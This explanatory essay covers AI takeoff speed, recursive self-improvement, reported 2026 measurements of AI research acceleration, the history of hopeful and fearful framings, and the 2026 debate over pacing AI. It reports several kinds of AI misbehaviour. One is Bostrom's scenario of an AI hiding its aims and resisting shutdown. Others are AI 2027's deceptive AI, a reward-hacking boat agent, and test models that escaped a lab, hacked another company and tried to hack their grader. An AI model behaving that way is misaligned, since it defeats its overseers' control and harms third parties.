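# Fast AI takeoff as a hope or a threat: the arguments, and how framing affects public opinion

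## What a fast takeoff is, and how it differs from an early one

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability. A fast takeoff lasts between a few days and about a year, which is too short for governments, courts and firms to respond in their usual way. A slow takeoff takes several years or more, which would still be quick by historical standards. Some writers hope for a fast takeoff as the quickest way to cure disease and end poverty, while others fear it as the most likely way for humanity to lose control of its future.

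Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. AI could be transformative well short of superintelligence, since a few hundred million competent digital office workers would probably be enough to transform society. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets the bar for superintelligence at doing work that would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper.

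Writers define a "slow" takeoff differently, so two people can expect much the same future and still disagree about whether to call it fast. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output doubles about every 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth around six times as fast.

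### Soon, fast and sudden

A timeline is the date at which someone expects a given level of AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level. If human-level AI arrived in 2028 and improved steadily until it reached superintelligence in 2040, the timeline would be short and the takeoff slow. If human-level AI arrived in 2045 and superintelligence followed in the spring of 2046, the timeline would be long and the takeoff fast.

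A patient waiting for a cure that only superintelligence could find should prefer the 2028 history, despite its slow takeoff, because the cure comes six years earlier. The choice is harder for a regulator, since the 2028 history leaves a year or two to prepare and twelve years to react, while the 2045 history leaves almost two decades to prepare and about a year to react. So a person can want powerful AI soon without wanting a fast takeoff, or the reverse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. People can also predict an abrupt takeoff while being vague about its date. According to *Intelligence explosion*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion, a common name for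 a takeoff in which AI drives its own improvement, within 100 years.

Speed also differs from continuity. A single discovery could produce a large jump in one week, followed by decades of modest progress. But if some measure of AI ability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year along a smooth curve. A record of smooth improvement is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

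### How AI could speed up AI research

A takeoff does not strictly require AI to improve itself. The DeepMind paper, as 新智元 describes it, considers a thousand copies of a human-level AI, with the number of copies growing tenfold each year as computing power expands. This smooth takeoff produces 100 million copies after five years. The paper counts them collectively as a superintelligence, since they share what they know and think a hundred times faster than people.

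Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. At first, researchers would use AI to write code, run experiments and read the results. They would get more done each month, so the next model would arrive sooner or be more capable. That model could do a larger share of the work, including parts that previously needed a person, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. If AI eventually did all of the research, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and hiring would no longer be a limit.

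Whether this loop produces a fast takeoff depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose that every doubling of AI ability also doubles the monthly output of research work, and that the first doubling takes six months. If each further doubling needs the same amount of work as the one before, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the whole series fits inside a year. If each needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third thirteen and a half. In this simplified case, progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before, and slows down if it needs more, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

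Some economic models predict many years of AI progress at the current rate within months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the nonprofit evaluator METR. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, claims that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That is longer than a fast takeoff, which is one reason to check exactly what kind of progress each forecast covers.

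Several bottlenecks could slow the loop, including any work that AI does not yet speed up. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, gives the simplest case. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and neither can substitute for the other, then even instant coding can at most double their output, because the other work still takes as long as before.

Another is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of discovery in that model rises only with the square root of labour, so nine times the labour triples the pace. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so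 AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Physical production changes more slowly than software because chips, power stations and laboratories have to be built. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that physical labour would limit economic growth, but argues that very capable AI would direct the available labour better and replace some physical tests with simulations. It therefore expects a software explosion first and a wider technological one later. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also begins with algorithms, the first of three feedback loops it describes. If that order is right, AI could improve rapidly for some time before hospitals and factories changed much.

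### How fast AI research is speeding up now

The most detailed public measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

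That estimate depends on one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to the tests. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

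The difference between speed and continuity also appears in these data. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Outsiders see only the public models, so they may notice an acceleration late.

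It is less certain how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

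Anthropic's own account has moved in the same direction. In a public document in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, that threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, a judgment it based more on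 what it expects of future models than on what it has seen in current ones.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a far larger change in the work of researchers. Suppose better algorithms and bigger training runs used to contribute equally to the growth of AI ability. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Under the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day, which is a bigger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten.

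None of this amounts to a fast takeoff yet. If the pace stayed doubled, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five, which is a slow takeoff. Cotra warns that the gains could compound. If each gain keeps producing the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the premise that matters most for a fast takeoff.

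Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company in October 2026. AI was automating some components of the work, and humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

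The two Google statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help can be large even if the slowest human step still sets the pace, as in the coding example above. The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain. The two companies may be progressing differently, or they may have measured different things, and Google was assessing itself. Work at one leading company is probably accelerating on tasks with clear right answers, but it is still unclear whether the whole industry is accelerating.

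### Hope and fear at either speed

People who expect a fast takeoff may welcome it or fear it. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, wanted a runaway rise in machine intelligence as soon as possible. He went on to fear much the same event. Mowshowitz expects that a takeoff as fast as the current figures indicate would go badly and probably kill everyone, though he allows that it might go well.

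People also disagree about slower AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, with a five-part plan for legislation. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even a slow transition is dangerous, because people could lose their influence step by step.

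| | Welcomed | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Yudkowsky in 1996: reach superintelligence as soon as possible | Mowshowitz: a passage this quick would probably kill everyone |
| **Slow takeoff** | Amodei: pace the frontier, with legislation to help | Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence little by little |

Whatever kind of takeoff they expect, writers also have to choose how to frame it. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. Two newspapers can start from the same forecast of a one-year takeoff, and one can present it as the end of cancer while the other presents it as the end of human control.

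## How the hopeful and the fearful accounts arose

The hopeful and fearful accounts of a fast takeoff grew out of the same forecast, and at first the same people held both. The best-known version is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", after which people would never need to invent anything else.

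Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. According to a Gizmodo article on the paper, they also tend to omit its opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. So Good wanted the machine soon and also thought it might be dangerous. But his condition relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and people could trust that explanation only if the machine already acted in their interests.

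Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. He wrote that this could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

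Good later became fearful. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in a 1998 autobiographical note, suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Good still expected the same machine, but now thought competition between countries would keep anyone from preventing a takeover.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued that nobody could prevent this, because people compete and the technology allows it. But he thought people could still choose starting conditions that would be less hostile to them.

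The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity and made it a hopeful idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated decades of exponential growth in computing and forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines, which makes Good's condition much less pressing, since the superintelligence would partly be us. The book has a long chapter on dangers, but it emphasizes the benefits. However, the best-known hopeful book about the singularity predicted a slow takeoff, with sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

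### Yudkowsky's reversal and Bostrom's book

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more impatient, partly because about 150,000 people were dying every day. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* rests on the simplest case of self-improving research, in which every doubling of computer speed needs the same amount of thought and nothing except thought takes time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the endless series is over within four years.

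In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build a superintelligent machine. He assumed that a mind far smarter than any person would work out what is right and then do it, so nobody needed to choose its goals in advance. In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, he explained how he came to think that intelligence does not supply good goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong ones would kill everyone. He was still as confident in an intelligence explosion, but he now thought its speed, which had once attracted him, might leave people no chance to correct a mistake. His institute changed its purpose too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

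Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fearful account its academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, contrary to what the young Yudkowsky had assumed. He also argued that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and stop people switching it off. An AI that understood its situation might therefore behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good aims.

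Takeoff speed matters to Bostrom's argument because a fast takeoff could put one project so far ahead that no rival AI or government could correct the problem if its AI had the wrong goals. He used "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, a shorter time scale than most writers use now, and would have called a one-year takeoff moderate. He did not oppose superintelligence itself. He thought humanity could have a vast future if it solved the problem of control first, and in 2026 he published a model of how long it is worth waiting.

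### What recent writers emphasize and leave out

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put both accounts on one chart. In its baseline, AI adds a fraction of a percentage point to economic output. The bank also considered one singularity in which machines end scarcity and another in which they end humanity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared the chart in the same newsletter issue as his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). Most recent writers focus almost entirely on one of these futures.

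The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that AI could end scarcity in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm a16z published in 2023. In his account, machines raise each worker's output, prices fall, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. If AI replaced all existing human labour, he says, productivity would take off at an unprecedented rate and prices would fall almost to zero. Andreessen wants the United States to push AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". Of the risks he discusses, he ranks Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest.

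Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He writes that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, so whether AI is alive has little to do with whether it could pursue an outcome that people do not want. He has a better point when he asks what observation would show the fear to be mistaken, and how anyone would know that danger was close. Partial answers existed by 2026, such as the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, but Andreessen was right that people who fear AI should answer these questions. In his own essay, he writes a good deal about what an economy would do with extremely capable AI but almost nothing about how people would keep control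 of it.

Dario Amodei also wrote about benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though more carefully. He predicted AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He expected experiments, clinical trials and human institutions to limit the pace, and he rejected the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days. He mostly set the risks aside there, but elsewhere he usually focused on them because he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depended on what people did about them. He also thought AI companies sound like propagandists when they dwell on benefits.

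Like his earlier essay, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thought it might be only a year or two away. The earlier essay described a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, which are the subject of this one. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, biological weapons worry him most, followed by dangers that include cyberattacks, swarms of armed drones and total surveillance. Its author is uneasy that Amodei uses China's surveillance state as part of his case for helping the United States stay ahead.

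Amodei also advised people to avoid "doomerism" when talking about AI risk. By this he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and treating the subject in a quasi-religious way. He thought sensational voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash, leaving politicians focused mainly on AI's opportunities. He asked for limited rules at first, and for much heavier action only if stronger evidence of concrete danger appeared. In June he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and by September he was asking for the whole industry to slow down.

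Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) makes the takeoff sound pleasant. Altman writes that the takeoff has started, that AI is already helping researchers build better AI, and that a decade of research might one day fit into a year or even a month. That would probably mean a fast takeoff, but he calls it gentle because people get used to each wonder and soon expect the next. He does say that developers should first make sure that AI reliably acts on what people want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he spends little time on this, and he does not discuss what would happen if research reached that pace before anyone had solved the problem.

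*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a similar technical story month by month, but with dread. A fictional company automates its coding and then its research, and has superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, the company races a Chinese rival while its AI hides its real aims, and the AI has killed nearly everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, returns to a model whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control of it, though a small committee ends up with enormous power. The takeoff is fast in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether the company slows down at one particular moment. The detail makes each step easy to inspect and criticize, but it can also make the path seem likelier than it is. The main story also gives little room to the possibility that automated research hits bottlenecks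 and slows down on its own.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, take a harder line in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI instead of designing it piece by piece, nobody can choose exactly what it ends up wanting. They say a superintelligence would probably want strange things and would have no reason to keep people alive, and they call for an international halt to work towards one. Their argument does not depend on an early date, or even a fast takeoff, because a superintelligence that arrived gradually in 2060 could still have aims that nobody chose. The book is less useful to readers who think the danger is real but moderate. The cures that a ban would delay hardly matter if death is nearly certain, but they matter a great deal if the chance is 10%, and the book says little about how to weigh them.

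Clark expresses both hope and fear about AI. He calls himself a technological optimist, which he defines as someone who thinks that very powerful AI is possible and may come soon, a definition that would include Yudkowsky. Clark is also optimistic about getting AI to work for people, but he is "deeply afraid" as well. One of his reasons is an experiment that OpenAI published in 2016, in which researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The agent never finished the race. It drove in circles, hitting the same high-scoring target and setting itself on fire each time. Clark thinks that today's language models have the same problem, since developers also train them on an imperfect measure of what people want. These models have also begun to write parts of the code for their own successors.

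Clark's main image compares the public to a child in a dark bedroom who hopes that the shape on the chair is a pile of clothes, when it is really a creature. This is less helpful than his example because it treats anyone who doubts a fast takeoff as a frightened child, which is unfair to people who doubt it for good reasons. He adds that some people are spending huge sums to persuade everyone that AI is just a tool, and not about to enter a "hard takeoff", another name for a fast one. He also recommends that experts spend less time pressing their own views of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to what worries everyone else.

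### The case that AI will change the world slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecast that most of the hopeful and fearful texts share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use them. Safety rules, habits and the need to learn from real use slow those later steps. So even if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, its effects would spread gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through fairly familiar means, such as audits and monitoring. They would rather make society better at absorbing harm than try to prevent anyone from obtaining dangerous AI.

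Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with this gap, since it covers only well-specified tasks. Their views are now closer to the other writers' on AI's capabilities than on its consequences.

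The argument from slow adoption is stronger against the hopeful account than against the fearful one. A new drug helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, so slow adoption delays the benefits. But an accident can happen inside the company that built the AI before it has any customers, as one did in July 2026.

### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) recounts. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Huxiu's Chinese article *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms in about sixty hours, at a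 cost of about $100,000. AI would need to do this kind of original research to speed up its own development.

On July 28, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 later. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei and Clark of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

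This request was narrower than most headlines suggested. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts it with the open letter of 2023, in which people mostly outside the leading laboratories asked for an immediate pause. The 2026 signers were insiders, and they wanted governments to develop the means to slow AI development before anyone decided whether to use them. They started from the same competition that Vinge had described in 1993, but concluded that countries and companies might manage to slow down together, whereas Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity.

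OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. In a podcast interview the same day, Altman said that the world might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new abilities. ABC11 also linked to a story from around the same time on his claim that the singularity had arrived and was "awesome for the world". These statements are consistent with the short timeline and slow takeoff that Altman had favoured in 2023, since someone who holds that view can be glad that the takeoff has begun and still want it to go more slowly.

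Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to the letter on the day it came out, although his own chief scientist had signed it. *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (The News International, 2026) reports that in one week he argued against centralised control of AI in an open letter, a newspaper opinion piece and a long interview. He said that no single benevolent superintelligence could be "simultaneously aligned with everyone at once" (Knapp, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, 2026). He is probably right, because people's wishes conflict. But that is a reason to keep several developers in the field, which a limit on speed could do if it applied to all of them.

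On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

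Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The percentage is a personal judgment that nobody has a good way to check. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because he runs that work and had little to gain by admitting it.

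Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He began with AI's benefits. His father had died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and he had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. He still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

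His first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. METR's later measurements support his claim about Anthropic, but give less support to his claim that this was happening across the industry, since Google found no significant acceleration of its own research in October.

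Amodei also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei worried that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could do much more. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The time estimate is a guess, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it, because if AI becomes more capable while its aims stay just as unreliable, each failure will do more damage.

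Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to stop training new models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought current models could teach them a lot, and that one or two extra years might greatly reduce the risk.

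Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Altman had already called for a compact between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman wrote on X that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the trade-off would be well worth it (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

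President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said some guardrails might be possible, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", and said that whoever wins at AI wins, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Trump treats slowing down as losing to China. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, so they disagree mainly about whether it can slow down and stay ahead. That depends on the size of the lead and on whether China would agree to slow down too, and Trump addressed neither. House Speaker Mike Johnson called for one big meeting with industry leaders. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

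On September 15 Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at the same conference in San Francisco. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one, and said that a company should pause if it notices that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Amodei said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value of existing AI, so they would still have plenty to gain even if progress froze. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both speeches and a post by Zuckerberg from the same day. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong incentive to align their agents, because people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask. Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to wait. Zuckerberg was still arguing against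 an industry-wide slowdown in late September, according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Zuckerberg's argument works only for faults that customers can see. A shopping agent that buys the wrong things will lose users quickly, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were under test and had no customers. An AI that behaves well for its users while it is weak, as Bostrom feared, would still sell well. Huang's rule has a similar gap, because it relies on each company noticing the danger in time. In a fast takeoff, companies would have less time to notice it, and rivals would gain on any company that paused to check.

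### Whose interests each account serves

Each side accuses the other of arguing for financial gain. Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge against the fearful side, using an analogy to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was harmful, while bootleggers supported the ban because they profited from illegal sales. He thinks AI has both groups, with sincere people asking for rules and large companies then shaping them to keep out competitors. He gives the example of American banking reform after 2008, which aimed to rein in the biggest banks and left them bigger. He also counts people who earn a living from studying AI risk among the bootleggers.

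After Clark's speech in 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others later said Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofit groups that favour government controls, and that Coxon denied it. Some sceptics think frightening claims are a form of advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Newsday notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

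The fearful side has some sound replies to the charge that its warnings are advertising. Good wrote about extermination in 1959, when nobody had an AI company to promote. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) argues that Altman and Amodei at least have a long record of concern, whether or not business has since compromised them. Coxon left the industry altogether, so promoting it is an unlikely motive. This record is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because someone can be sincerely afraid and still favour rules that happen to suit their employer. Huxiu makes roughly this point about the July letter. Regulation would raise the cost of entering the field and help the leading companies, but the signers had also seen AI's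 abilities growing faster than people's ability to check them.

The same suspicion applies to the hopeful side. Huang's company sells the chips that AI companies use, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) accuses Zuckerberg of opposing a slowdown because Meta is trying to catch up with its rivals. In his defence, Zuckerberg can point to the delay of Muse, and he says that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve people and is not racing towards self-improving AI. Andreessen grants that AI companies are greedy but thinks this helps everyone, because they make the most money by selling to the whole world at a price people can afford. That may well explain why AI gets cheaper, but it does not show that a company would pay for safety measures that protect people other than its customers.

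Each company's interest is also hard to identify. Barmann thinks that Meta opposes a slowdown because it is behind, but a slowdown at the frontier could give a lagging company time to catch up. Huxiu reports that some critics of the July letter make the reverse argument, suspecting that leading companies that had lost ground wanted regulators to change the rules. If being behind can explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to it, it explains little. Andreessen himself says that naming people's motives is not enough, and that their arguments deserve an answer.

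Actions that go against a company's own interests are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Meta held back a product. None of the three has promised to slow its research while its rivals carry on. The July letter blames competition for that, which is believable but doesn't settle the question of motive. A company that sincerely feared a fast takeoff and one that wanted to shut out competitors would both ask for rules that bind everybody. It would be easier to tell them apart by the details of the rules. Limits on only the largest training runs would mostly burden the leading companies, while an expensive licence for every developer would protect them.

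## What delay costs, and when it is worth paying

The strongest argument for reaching superintelligence soon is that people die while they wait for it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If superintelligence would let doctors prevent most of these deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year it is delayed. The argument holds whatever its proponents' motives, and some people who fear AI, such as Amodei, accept its premise.

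Slow adoption does not remove the harm of delay. If new treatments took ten years to reach patients, delaying AI by a year would still delay each treatment by a year, and the people who died during that year would not receive it.

A catastrophe would also kill people, so the deaths caused by delay can be roughly compared with the deaths it might prevent. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths. A year's delay therefore saves lives overall only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This calculation includes only people alive today and treats every death as an equal loss.

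### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. Surgery is much more dangerous on the day itself but offers many more years if it succeeds. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

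Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether AIs have moral status.

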